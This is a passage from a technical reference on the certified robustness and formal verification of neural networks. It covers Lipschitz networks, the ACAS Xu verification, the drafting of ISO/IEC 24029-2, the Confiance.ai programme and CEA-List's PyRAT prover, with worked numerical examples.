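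1-Lipschitz networks also need a different training objective. An ordinary network can improve its training result by making all its scores larger, but a 1-Lipschitz network can do this only to a limited extent. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020) proposed a two-part objective for problems with two classes. The first part pushes the average scores of the two classes as far apart as possible. For a 1-Lipschitz function, the largest possible gap equals the smallest average distance that the examples of one class would have to move to match the other. The second part penalises examples whose scores are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Most of the paper's authors worked in Toulouse, and several were also in DEEL's core team or among the white paper's authors.

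### What the guarantee costs

Making a network 1-Lipschitz does not by itself reduce its accuracy. Dividing all of its scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and keeps their ranking, so every decision stays the same. But the gaps between the scores would be tiny, and the certificates would be useless. Accuracy falls when designers demand large gaps. If two pictures of different classes are a distance of 1 apart, no classifier can get both right and certify both beyond a radius of 0.5.

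Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test examples that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen distance. Brau and colleagues note that one of the main training settings for raising certified robust accuracy at large distances also causes a larger drop in ordinary accuracy. They compare two networks on one picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top scores, but its decision flipped at a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network certified a distance of about 0.24.

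A distance of 0.24 is still very small. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, usually between 0 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, each number can shift by about 0.004, roughly one step on a screen's 256-level brightness scale. Darkening every value by 0.1 moves the picture a distance of about 5.5, more than twenty times as far. The certificate protects against an attacker who makes tiny changes, but it doesn't cover the changes caused by dusk or rain.

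Network size was the other obstacle. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier Lipschitz systems had at most 32 million parameters, struggled to fit even CIFAR-100, a small benchmark with 100 classes, and did much worse on ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs. Their own networks have one to two billion parameters and raised certified robust accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at a distance of 1 compared with earlier Lipschitz networks. They achieved this by updating the orthogonal matrices directly during training and by using layers that shift parts of the image sideways where a CNN would use operations that need more computation. All three work at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, so this advance did not come from Toulouse.

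More training data also raises certified robust accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5%. At that rate, adding 20% would take 16 times as much data. The best result on CIFAR-10 without certificates is 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images. A better attack than those the researchers tried could lower that figure.

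The extra computing time for 1-Lipschitz layers has become modest. *Orthogonium* (2026), a library of many kinds of these layers, runs about 10% slower than ordinary image layers on ImageNet. The Toulouse training objective also remains in use. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) applied objectives of this type to networks that return a set of possible answers instead of one.

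Two problems limit how far a certifier could rely on the method. The first is attention, the central operation in the transformers behind today's language models. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so its rate of change, like that of x², has no upper limit. Researchers have built substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those for image networks. This is a difficulty for DEEL's second phase, because transformers dominate work on text.

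The second is rounding, which the Astrée team also had to handle in flight software. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the reference program for GloRo, a Lipschitz method from the United States. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set at a distance of 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. A common way of estimating a layer's stretch also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. Delseny and colleagues had warned in 2021 that engineers must check whether the Lipschitz property survives the move from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers on the final hardware.

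### A collision avoidance system with a backup

The workgroup chose ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system that Katz and colleagues had analysed, as its first test case. Pagetti calls it the simplest situation, because the original lookup table gives the right answer for every input. In 2021 Mathieu Damour, Claire Pagetti and eight colleagues published a hybrid design that keeps the idea of replacing the table with 45 small networks, but adds a safety net wherever the networks do not reproduce the table well.

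To find those places, the researchers divided the input space into millions of small boxes. For each box, a solver computes which advisories the network can give inside it. The network passes if the table also gives each of those advisories somewhere in the same box. This is a weaker requirement than agreement at every point. If the table says "clear of conflict" in one half of a box and "weak left" in the other, a network that swaps the two advisories still passes. Smaller boxes make the check stricter, but more of them are needed.

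ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) compared the original networks with versions trained in other ways, including with deel-lip:

| Networks | Speeds fixed, 304,000 boxes: time | Boxes proved | All five inputs, about 36 million boxes: time | Boxes proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 5 days | 84% | over a year | n/a |
| Adversarially trained | 17 hours | 94% | 29 days | 93.4% |
| "Corner" variant | 32 hours | 90% | over a month | n/a |
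| deel-lip | 26 minutes | 92% | 3 days | 92.9% |

The deel-lip networks passed verification on slightly fewer boxes than the adversarially trained ones, but verifying them was about 40 times faster in the smaller case and 10 times faster in the larger one. This is probably because a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't vary much within a box, so the solver's bounds stay tight.

About 7% of the boxes in the larger case, some 2.6 million, remained without a proof. In some, the network may disagree with the table, while in others the solver may have been unable to decide. The backup makes this acceptable because the safety argument no longer needs the networks to be right everywhere. The proofs cover about 93% of boxes but not necessarily 93% of encounters, since aircraft may spend more time in some boxes than in others.

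The workgroup also ran simulations and wrote parts of an assurance case, a structured argument that the evidence supports the safety claim. Its formal tools came largely from abroad. Pagetti lists Reluplex and its successor Marabou, from Stanford, and ERAN, an abstract interpretation tool from Zurich.

### From collision avoidance to images

Networks that process images have no lookup table to be checked against. For camera-based landing, the intended system finds the runway in a picture, locates its main features and calculates the aircraft's position from them. In 2023 Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus and colleagues released LARD, an open dataset for finding the runway. According to ANITI, the training images show 33 runways and were made with Google Earth Studio and Microsoft Flight Simulator, while the test set has synthetic images of 79 runways and real footage of 38. The real footage lets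 researchers check whether a network trained on synthetic pictures still works on actual landings. That year, ANITI listed formal verification of image-based systems as future work.

The workgroup turned to statistics for another image task, recognising railway signals. It found that a well-controlled development process was not enough because there were too many sources of uncertainty, such as differences between datasets. Pagetti proposes combining the usual safety analysis with conformal prediction, which uses extra examples to choose a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

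The standard guarantee averages that probability over all possible training sets and all future pictures. A stricter version holds for the training set the engineers actually used, but needs more examples. Pagetti's ideal is a guarantee for the individual picture, such as the one of the signal ahead of a given train, but that requires knowing the distribution of inputs. So the same workgroup used proofs for a small network with five inputs and statistical guarantees for images.

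### Where the results went

Pagetti says the use cases were meant to inform two standards groups, EUROCAE WG-114/SAE G-34, which is writing guidance on machine learning in aviation, and the automotive group working on SOTIF. Members of the workgroup sat in both, and ANITI also reported regular discussions with EASA. ANITI made contributing to the new aviation standards a main objective of its certification chair, which Pagetti holds. Some results went directly to companies, such as DecoMon, an open-source verification toolbox that Ducoffe developed and Airbus business units use.

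Neither Pagetti nor ANITI lists SC 42 among the recipients. This makes sense for companies that sell certified products, because an aircraft maker usually satisfies the authorities by following standards they already recognise, which don't include a general ISO document on neural networks.

Arnault Ioualalen of Numalis, the editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, is the one direct personal link between the workgroup and the standards. Delseny and colleagues thank him as an invited speaker but don't give the date or subject of his talk. He therefore knew the group, and it had probably heard about his work, but this doesn't show that either side took text or ideas from the other.

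The white paper's chapters on robustness and verifiability do not mention the ISO/IEC series. Part 1 came out in the same month as the final white paper, so it could not have drawn on that version, although an earlier one existed from June 2020. The white paper also uses the term "local robustness" for something close to what Part 1 calls "stability". ISO/IEC doesn't publish the names of Part 1's contributors, so other people may have worked on both. DEEL's influence on the aviation work is documented, but its influence on ISO/IEC 24029 is only plausible.

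## Writing the formal methods standard, 2020–2023

SC 42 started work on Part 2 in 2020, before it had published Part 1. The main reason ISO/IEC gave for the work, in new work item proposal N 478, is that experiments are a poor guide to a neural network's behaviour. Good performance on some inputs may not carry over to others, and a tiny change to an input can drastically alter the network's behaviour. Testing every input would solve this, but there are usually far too many, and some networks work in an open domain that is hard to delimit.

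ISO/IEC later put the number of possible 8-bit colour pictures with n pixels at up to 256^(3n). For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 1,024 pixels, that is about 10^7398. A machine testing a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27. Almost all of these pictures are meaningless noise, but to skip them, someone has to specify exactly which pictures a camera could record.

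The proposal still left room for testing. Statistical and empirical methods could provide a first framework for validation, and formal methods would then establish properties on whole domains, "not just isolated inputs". It took two measures from Part 1, the uncertainty of a network that outputs numbers and the maximum stable space, and said that engineers needed guidance on using them. An engineer who assesses a network formally should ask three questions:

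1. Which property should the system have, and how can I translate it into terms that a formal method can prove?
2. How can I express the properties I have checked at a higher level?
3. Which formal method suits the kind of property I need?

An engineer who wants a camera system to recognise cars in bad weather has to turn "bad weather" into a set of pixel values that a solver can work with. Afterwards, the engineer has to explain what 10,000 small proofs about pictures imply for the car. Part 2 has a clause on properties and another on choosing a method, but no separate clause on this last step.

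Numalis' *Saimple* (2020), a brochure for the company's verification tool, says that 15 countries supported the launch, which would be just under half of SC 42's 31 participating members that December. Numalis doesn't name the countries or say whether they only voted for the project or also supplied experts. If the figure is right, the French initiative had considerable foreign support from the start, but the only evidence comes from the editor's own company.

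### From draft to standard

ISO/IEC put the draft to a 12-week vote from 12 July to 4 October 2022, registered the final draft for formal approval in January 2023, and published the 23-page standard that August.

The 2022 draft's foreword attributes the text to SC 42 alone, while the published foreword adds the collaboration with JTC 21. After the draft had passed its main vote, a notice from the British standards body BSI, *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, invited comments on a proposal to adopt Part 2. The draft already had the same main clauses as the published standard, so the structure was settled by then. JTC 21 probably contributed a route to European adoption more than content, although some experts, including Ioualalen, work in both committees.

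The final text differs from the draft in several places that affect what a user must do:

- The draft said that a domain "needs to be" determined by clearly defined attributes if it is to be of practical use. The standard says it "shall be".
- The draft gave three conditions for a fair comparison of networks. The standard turns them into requirements.
- The draft said that sensitivity analysis "shall be used" to prove that a network stays bounded. In the standard, anyone who uses sensitivity analysis for this purpose has to apply it over a domain, but can choose another method.

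So the final stages tightened some obligations and loosened another. ISO/IEC does not say which countries asked for the changes.

The number of defined terms also rose from 10 to 18, and two of the entries contain errors. ISO/IEC (2023) defines sensitivity as the extent to which a network's output varies when its inputs change, but the note below contradicts this by describing a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. In the draft, sensitivity meant responding to informative changes. Part 2 also defines "model checking" as the "formal expression of a theory", which was the draft's definition of a "model" in the context of model checking.

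Neither slip changes a requirement, but other documents rely on these definitions. ISO/IEC lists Part 2 as a normative reference in the draft of Part 3, so some of Part 2's content counts as part of Part 3's requirements. However, the draft defines stability separately, as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations.

### The domain

Part 2 defines a domain as the "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". A network that processes text can receive an unlimited number of texts, but sentence length is limited, so maximum sentence length can be an attribute. For a system that captures faces, the attributes might be a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels, visibility of more than 70% of the face, and a camera position no more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below it.

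The attributes have to be clearly defined. ISO/IEC also recommends that the domain description be sufficient for the task, that the training data represent the data expected in use, and that the robustness specification set bounds on the attributes.

Some domains are much easier to use in a proof than others. A solver can work with "each pixel changes by at most 0.01" but not "70% of the face is visible", because no simple formula defines which pixel values satisfy the second condition. For changes in the environment, ISO/IEC therefore suggests verifying the network against "relevant proxy specifications".

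Fog shows what such a proxy could look like. If each pixel value x lies between 0 for black and 1 for white, the assessor can model fog of density t by mixing in some white:

x′ = (1 − t)·x + t

At t = 0.3, the fog formula changes a dark pixel from 0.2 to 0.44. For one picture, the whole domain depends on a single number t, say between 0 and 0.3, and a formal method can cover every value in that range. This takes far less work than letting 3,072 numbers vary independently. But real fog thickens with distance, while the formula treats near and far objects alike, so the proof would cover the formula and give only indirect evidence about real fog.

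The standard calls a domain "bounded" if it contains a finite number of objects, which may confuse mathematicians. Under this definition, the inputs between 0.96 and 1.04 form an unbounded domain, because there are infinitely many numbers in that range. The range is bounded on a computer, which stores only finitely many numbers.

### Four properties and their criteria

ISO/IEC names four robustness properties and adds that new ones may arise. Each has a criterion that ties the property to a particular domain so that someone can check it.

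| Property | Question | What the criterion has to contain | ISO/IEC's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | Does the output stay the same? | Requirement: the domain, the output values and the expected stability property | A classifier's decision holds for every input in the domain |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary? | Requirement: the domain and the thresholds | None, but it suits networks that output numbers |
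| Relevance | Which inputs matter most? | Recommendation: the domain and the expected results, or at least a method for evaluating the results | The most relevant pixels in a picture of a vehicle are on its wheels |
| Reachability | Can the system get into certain states over several steps? | Recommendation: it should hold for a given set of initial states | An aircraft following the network's advice never reaches a collision |

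To assess stability, an assessor can ask a closed question, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or an open one, such as what the largest stable domain is. In the two-neuron example from the start of this reference, the closed question might be whether the answer stays "yes" when each input moves by up to 0.04. The largest stable domain extended 0.0625 in each direction.

Proving that a network still performs well on noisy inputs requires stating a stability property. This property is useful only where the assessor knows in advance that the right answer stays roughly the same when the input changes slightly. In a chaotic system, where a tiny change in the input should produce a very different output, a stable network would be wrong. ISO/IEC recommends against using stability for such systems, except to compare networks.

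**Sensitivity.** When each input to the two-neuron network moves by up to 0.04, the score ranges from 0.09 to 0.41, at most 0.16 from its original value of 0.25. On this domain, the network would meet a sensitivity threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.1. A sensitivity analysis can also show how much each input contributes to the variation. Near this point the score equals 1.5·x1 − 2.5·x2, so x2 accounts for 0.10 of the 0.16 and x1 for 0.06.

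The Lipschitz constants that DEEL worked with are a kind of sensitivity threshold that holds for all inputs. The similarity comes from the mathematics and is not evidence that the standard's drafters borrowed from Toulouse.

**Relevance.** The last calculation ranked x2 above x1 by effect on the output. A relevance property specifies what such a ranking should be. The aim is to show that a network performs well for the right reasons. A network that recognises vehicles mainly from the road beneath them may be stable under small changes and still fail on a car parked on grass. For a network that predicts engine faults, the developer might check that an overheating alarm counts heavily towards the prediction.

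ISO/IEC acknowledges that relevance can cause disputes, because two networks may rely on different inputs and both be acceptable. It recommends agreeing beforehand on how to resolve conflicting results, for example by a vote among the experts. It also recommends using relevance for tasks that humans can do, so that human judgement can serve as the reference. When a person decides whether a result is acceptable, the developer can turn that decision into an automated test.

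**Reachability.** Stability, sensitivity and relevance concern the answers the network gives to a set of inputs. Reachability concerns what happens when a system acts on those answers repeatedly. In a collision avoidance system, for example, the analysis could go as follows:

1. Choose a set of initial positions and speeds for the two aircraft.
2. Compute every advisory the network could give for that set.
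3. Use a model of how aircraft move to compute every position they could be in a moment later.
4. Treat those positions as the new set and repeat until the encounter is over.

If none of the sets contains a collision, the network passes for every initial position. The ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked on ACAS Xu covered only the network's scores and advisories at a given moment, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give a sequence of advisories that leads to a crash.

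Reachability is also more demanding. The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess accumulates with each step, as slack does in a deep network. The result also depends on the model of the environment. If the model assumes that the aircraft turns at once but it actually turns five seconds later, the proof has little bearing on the real encounter. When the environment involves chance, the assessor computes the probability of reaching the failure states.

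### What the standard requires

Besides "shall" requirements, the clause on robustness properties contains recommendations, marked "should", and permissions, marked "may":

| Word | Where it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Shall | Define a domain by clear attributes. State a stability property to prove performance on noisy inputs. Define the domain, output values and property for a stability criterion, and the domain and thresholds for a sensitivity criterion. Compare networks only on the same task, domain and objective. |
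| Should | Describe the domain well enough for the task. Use representative training data. Set bounds on the attributes. Present the domain and expected results for a relevance criterion. Include a way to resolve conflicting relevance results. |
| May | Use stability, sensitivity or relevance criteria to compare networks. |

These requirements govern how a developer states a robustness claim, but not how robust the network has to be. The clause sets no minimum distance, no maximum variation and no share of inputs for which a proof must succeed, and it doesn't prescribe a tool. A developer has to state the sensitivity threshold but can choose any number.

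For example, a developer could claim that the two-neuron network's answer stays "yes" when each input changes by up to 0.001. The claim is true and specifies the domain, the output and the property, so an auditor could not object to it under these requirements, even if the sensors in actual use are off by 0.1. A customer, a regulator or someone writing a standard for a particular industry would have to decide that 0.001 is too small.

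Leaving the numbers out makes sense because SC 42 writes for all industries, and a sensible threshold for a landing system would be useless for a program that sorts holiday photographs. It also makes agreement easier, because a committee of some thirty countries is more likely to accept a common way of stating claims than a common pass mark. As a result, though, following Part 2 does not by itself show that a network is safe.

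### Methods and stages

Part 2 divides formal methods into five kinds:

- **Solvers**, such as Reluplex.
- **Abstract interpretation**, the method behind Astrée.
- **Reachability analysis in deterministic environments**, where each action has one possible result.
- **Reachability analysis in non-deterministic environments**, where the result can vary.
- **Model checking**, which explores the states a system can get into and checks whether they satisfy a requirement.

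One type of solver, for mixed-integer linear programming, describes the network by linear inequalities plus some variables that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose that a ReLU has input z and output h, and that z lies between l and u. When l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is undecided, and the solver represents it with a 0-or-1 variable a and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

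If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. In the two-neuron network with e = 0.3, the input to the first ReLU lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so it would need a 0-or-1 variable like a, as does every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. The solver then looks for the lowest possible score. If that score is above zero, the decision holds on the whole domain.

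Abstract interpretation has the same status in Part 2 as the other four kinds of method. It was the only assessment technique with its own annex in Part 1, so by this measure the French tradition is less prominent in Part 2, even though the whole document is about formal methods.

Part 2 also follows a network through its life cycle, from development to daily use:

| Stage | Uses of formal methods |
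| --- | --- |
| Design and development | Identifying the features that the network recognises, and checking separability, which concerns how well it keeps classes apart |
| Verification and validation | Covering parts of the input domain, and measuring the impact of perturbations |
| Deployment | Assessing robustness as the network goes into use |
| Operation and monitoring | Assessing robustness on the domain of operation, and tracking changes in robustness |

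Formal methods remain useful after release because a proof applies to only one set of weights and one domain. The proof no longer covers the system if engineers retrain the network or if the system moves to a place where conditions fall outside that domain.

### Four types of network

The choice of method depends partly on how the network works inside, so ISO/IEC discusses four architectures.

**Piecewise linear networks** include those with ReLUs. They behave like a collection of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the input space. The two-neuron network consists of four:

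| Region | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Both ReLUs active | 1.5·x1 − 2.5·x2 |
| Only the first active | 2·x1 − 2·x2 |
| Only the second active | −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 |
| Neither active | 0 |

Some methods convert the network into a set of formulas and then examine which inputs dominate each one. Others verify the network by using a solver to search for the worst case. ISO/IEC says that most current neural networks are piecewise linear. That may have been true by number in 2023, but the transformers behind language models are not piecewise linear, and they have since become far more important.

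Binarised networks restrict their activations to two values, which saves memory and time. An assessor can translate such a network exactly into a Boolean formula whose solutions are all the network's valid input-output pairs. A SAT solver can then search for a pair that breaks the property being checked. The translation avoids the rounding error that had undermined the Reluplex proofs.

**Recurrent networks** read a sequence step by step and keep an internal state. A recurrent classifier can behave like a machine with infinitely many states, which is too many to explore one by one. One approach is to train a finite-state machine to imitate the network, then apply model checking to the imitation, which ISO/IEC calls a shadow model. A proof about the shadow model carries over to the network only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. Abstract interpretation can avoid the need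 for this bound by working on the network directly, and researchers have used it to prove local robustness for recurrent networks that classify images, sound and motion sensor data.

Transformers are the hardest networks to verify. They use self-attention, which builds a new representation of each part of the input, such as a word, by combining information from all the other parts. ISO/IEC calls self-attention layers the most challenging part of verifying the robustness of transformers. The multiplications in self-attention also hinder Lipschitz certificates.

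Multiplication can make interval bounds too loose. If a number v lies between −1 and 1, for example, its square lies between 0 and 1. An interval method that treats the two factors as independent allows for −1 times 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. This can happen at every position and in every layer of a transformer.

The 2023 ISO/IEC standard describes one method that divides a transformer layer into sub-layers, each containing operations of a single kind. Linear operations and functions that act on one number at a time are easy to bound, but the operations inside self-attention need special treatment. The standard covers transformers only by reporting this early research, and it includes a general caution that formal methods can have problems of scale.

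### Who else contributed

ISO/IEC names only the two committees in the foreword, so the public text does not identify the other drafters. Two of the verification methods it cites by name, Fast-Lin – Fast-Lip and CROWN, came from researchers at American universities and IBM. The citations show that the drafters knew the American work, but not that any of those researchers took part in SC 42.

The content of the clauses is weaker evidence of who suggested them. Reachability analysis of aircraft collision avoidance was an American research topic, so an American expert may have suggested that clause, but DEEL in Toulouse had also chosen ACAS Xu as its test case. The editor's company is a more obvious possible source for the clause on relevance.

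### The editor's own tool

The Numalis brochure for Saimple carries a copyright line of 2020, but it mentions the publication of Part 1 in 2021, so at least some of the text is later. It advertises two outputs that match properties in Part 2:

| Saimple | Part 2 |
| --- | --- |
| "Dominance graphs", next to promises to measure how a model's stability varies | Stability |
| "Relevance masks", next to promises to link a decision directly to the inputs | Relevance |

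The brochure doesn't explain how to read either output. A dominance graph presumably plots each class's range of possible scores over the domain. If the score for "car" stays between 0.6 and 0.8 and every other class stays below 0.3, "car" dominates and the decision is stable. If its range overlaps another class's, the result is inconclusive. A relevance mask presumably highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the decision.

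The wording is also similar. In its brochure, Numalis tells customers that they can validate a network "not on isolated inputs but on a domain of use", which closely resembles the sentence about whole domains in the 2020 proposal. It also suggests using Saimple in design, training and validation, much as Part 2 applies formal methods at several stages of the life cycle. Because the brochure's date is uncertain, the similarity could mean that the product shaped the standard, that the standard shaped the marketing, or simply that Ioualalen worked on both.

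The match between the standard and Saimple is far from complete. Saimple's brochure doesn't mention collision states or models of the environment, which reachability analysis needs. It lists support for convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, but not for transformers, which Part 2 covers. A standard written solely to fit Saimple would have omitted reachability analysis and transformers.

The worry about a conflict of interest is still reasonable. Numalis says that Saimple enables compliance with standards, "particularly those setting robustness requirements", so its chief executive edited requirements that his company's product helps customers meet. Numalis also says in the brochure that it is "in charge of the topic of neural network robustness" in SC 42, which overstates an editor's role.

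The usual reply to concerns about commercial influence is that the ISO procedure protects against it. The working group had to reach consensus, and countries had to approve the draft by a two-thirds majority. The standard covers several kinds of method, many of them available in free university tools, and no requirement in its clause on properties favours Saimple. Companies also write many technical standards, because they employ many of the people who understand the subject. If everyone with a commercial interest in verifying neural networks had stayed away in 2020, few experts would have remained.

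Consensus rules limit what an editor can put into a text, which is a good answer to the charge that Ioualalen wrote his product into the requirements. They do less to limit which texts people propose. Part 1 had said that statistical methods were the most common way to assess robustness, yet SC 42 wrote the formal methods standard first, and the statistical one is still unfinished in 2026. That order helped the few companies selling formal verification. One innocent explanation is that fewer engineers had used formal methods, so engineers needed more guidance on them.

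If the editor's commercial interests affected the content of Part 2, they most likely affected the choice to include relevance. Any standard on formal verification would include stability, since nearly all the research on robustness was about it. Relevance is a less obvious choice, because researchers usually treat the reasons for a network's decision as a matter of explainability, and Numalis sells Saimple as a tool for both robustness and explainability. ISO/IEC says that relevance allows the robustness of a system to be "justified and not just asserted", which is a sensible argument. The standard only recommends what a relevance criterion should contain, so any effect on those who have to comply with it is small.

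## Confiance.ai and its tools, 2021–2024

Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for trust) was an industrial research programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems. It began in January 2021 and was due to end in September 2024. It was the technology pillar of the Grand Défi, the French state programme to secure, certify and improve the reliability of AI systems. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) describes the other two pillars as standards and the evaluation of applications. The state funded the standards work separately, at AFNOR.

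Thirteen organisations founded Confiance.ai. Nine were companies: Air Liquide (industrial gases), Airbus, Atos and Sopra Steria (IT services), Naval Group (warships), Renault, Safran (aircraft engines), Thales (defence and aerospace electronics) and Valeo (car parts). The others were the CEA, the computer science institute Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry in Toulouse, and IRT SystemX, a technology institute near Paris that led the programme. The French AI news site ActuIA gives the budget as €45 million over four years, 50% more than DEEL's first phase. By March 2024 the programme had 25 industrial partners, including 15 start-ups, and 17 academic partners, according to CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* (2024). CEA-List, the CEA's institute for digital systems, built the main formal tools.

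Many of Confiance.ai's founders knew each other from Toulouse. Engineers from Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and IRT Saint Exupéry had written much of DEEL's white paper on certification, and CEA-List (2021) named DEEL among the efforts Confiance.ai could rely on.

### What the companies wanted

A company that brought a use case to Confiance.ai had to provide a function built with AI, access to its data, and the person responsible for the product. Some authority, inside or outside the company, also had to have raised a doubt about accepting the function. The programme's task was to find evidence that would satisfy that authority, and a mathematical proof was only one possible kind.

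Formal proof was best suited to aeronautics. Airbus contributed ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, whose lookup table defines exactly what the neural networks have to do. No such table exists for the aerial image classifier that Airbus also contributed, or for Safran's inspection task.

The car industry had two problems. Valeo wanted to assess a network that interprets road scenes, which nobody can specify completely. Carmakers also buy smart cameras whose suppliers don't disclose the code, training data or development methods. The formal methods described so far require the network's weights, so a buyer without the weights can't use them. Braunschweig and colleagues expected that in such cases the programme would mostly give carmakers good questions to ask their suppliers.

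In manufacturing, Renault had a network that judged welds from photographs, but its quality managers did not trust it. In energy and gas, Air Liquide wanted to forecast demand for liquid air and later to count gas bottles outdoors in rain, snow and darkness. In defence, Thales worked on finding objects in aerial images. Thales wanted an engineering process strict enough to justify deploying a learned component in a critical system, a broader aim than proving a single property.

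In its first year the programme chose low-criticality applications, such as those where a human still checks the result. Formal proof is most valuable where an error can kill people, so these applications were not the ones that needed it most.

### The method and its nine groups of components

The programme organised its work around four stages of building a learned component: preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Another strand covered the engineering and certification of the whole system. The programme produced a method that an engineering team can follow from the first statement of purpose to daily operation.

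On 7 March 2024 the partners opened the method to outsiders through a public website, which they called a body of knowledge. CEA-List counted 120 published documents and more than 60 software components, of which the programme had developed 30 itself. The components fall into nine groups:

- end-to-end engineering
- managing data over its life cycle
- managing models and components over their life cycle
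- evaluating components
- deploying components
- managing the system in operation
- robustness
- explainability
- quantifying uncertainty

Robustness is one of nine concerns, and formal proof is only part of it. The programme also worked on making networks more robust, with methods including the 1-Lipschitz networks that DEEL had developed, training on adversarial examples, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability but not with certainty.

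### PyRAT: bounding outputs and splitting the problem

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) is CEA-List's prover for neural networks. The CEA has developed it since 2019, before Confiance.ai began. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall report using it on Confiance.ai's industrial cases. They acknowledge state funding that came through IRT SystemX, as well as two EU research projects, SPARTA and TRUMPET, and a European Defence Fund project.

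The user supplies a network and a property, which gives a range for each input and a condition on the outputs, such as "the first output is at least 3". Part 2 requires much the same elements in a stability criterion. Any prover needs them, so the resemblance is not evidence that either influenced the other.

PyRAT first looks for a counterexample, using random points and adversarial attacks. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property by abstract interpretation. The version that needs the least computation uses intervals, as in the two-neuron example at the start of this reference. Intervals failed in that example when each input could move by 0.06, because they do not record that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

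A zonotope keeps track of this. It writes every quantity as a central value plus shared noise terms, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1:

x1 = 1 + 0.06·n1
x2 = 0.5 + 0.06·n2

The hidden neurons and the score then inherit the same noise terms:

h1 = 0.5 + 0.06·n1 − 0.06·n2
h2 = 1.5 + 0.06·n1 + 0.06·n2
y = 2·h1 − 0.5·h2 = 0.25 + 0.09·n1 − 0.15·n2

The lowest possible score is 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.15 = 0.01, so a single pass proves that the answer stays "yes". Intervals gave −0.05, which was inconclusive.

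PyRAT's use of zonotopes draws on earlier French research. Lemesle and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Eric Goubault, who worked on rounding analysis at the CEA, for how to make zonotopes safe against rounding errors. The citation links neural network verification to research from the era of aircraft software.

Zonotopes lose precision at undecided ReLUs. For example, when each input can move by 0.3, the input z to the first ReLU lies between −0.1 and 1.1. PyRAT replaces the bent line of the ReLU with a straight band that contains it, here the region between 0.917·z and 0.917·z + 0.092, and represents the band's width with a new noise term. Every undecided ReLU adds such a term, and the extra width accumulates.

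If the bounds are too loose, PyRAT divides the problem into smaller ones and analyses each. It can do this in two ways.

**Splitting the inputs.** PyRAT estimates which input influences the property most, cuts that input's range into parts, and repeats the analysis on each part. Even plain intervals can succeed this way. In the failed case above, x1 ranges from 0.94 to 1.06. With this range cut into eight equal parts, the interval method gives a lowest score of 0.0025 on the worst part and higher scores on the others, so the decision holds on all of them. This takes eight analyses instead of one. With many inputs, as in a picture, the number of parts grows too fast.

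PyRAT splits on an undecided ReLU and analyses its positive and negative cases separately, as Reluplex did. For the same network with a movement of 0.3, intervals give a lower bound of −1.05 on the score and a zonotope gives −0.93, so neither proves that the score never falls below −0.9.

With the ReLU active, the score is 1.5·x1 − 2.5·x2, but only points where x1 is at least x2 count. PyRAT builds this condition into the formula by subtracting a multiple m of (x1 − x2). At the points that count, the subtraction can only lower the score. The minimum of the new formula over the whole set of inputs is therefore a valid lower bound for any m that is zero or more:

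| m | Formula | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5·x1 − 2.5·x2 | −0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 | −0.85 |
| 1.5 | −x2 | −0.80 |

The case with the ReLU inactive also gives −0.80, so the property holds. PyRAT searches for a good m step by step and can stop at any time, because a poor m loosens the bound but never makes it false.

Lemesle and colleagues measured how much splitting helps. The mooring network in the table below detects failed anchor lines on offshore platforms and came from a collaboration with Technip Energies.

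| Network | Properties | One pass with simple zonotopes | After splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mooring lines: 7 inputs, 75 hidden neurons | 4 | None settled | 4 proved |
| ACAS Xu: 5 inputs | 186 | 4 proved, 13 refuted | 138 proved, 47 refuted, 1 open (split on inputs) |
| CIFAR-100 pictures: 3,072 inputs, 2.5 million parameters | 100 | 12 refuted | 32 proved, 12 refuted, 56 open (split on ReLUs) |

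The ACAS Xu run took about 49 minutes. The benchmark is derived from the ten properties that took Reluplex about ten days in 2017, though computers had also improved by then. On the small images, PyRAT left more than half of the properties unresolved within its limit of 100 seconds each.

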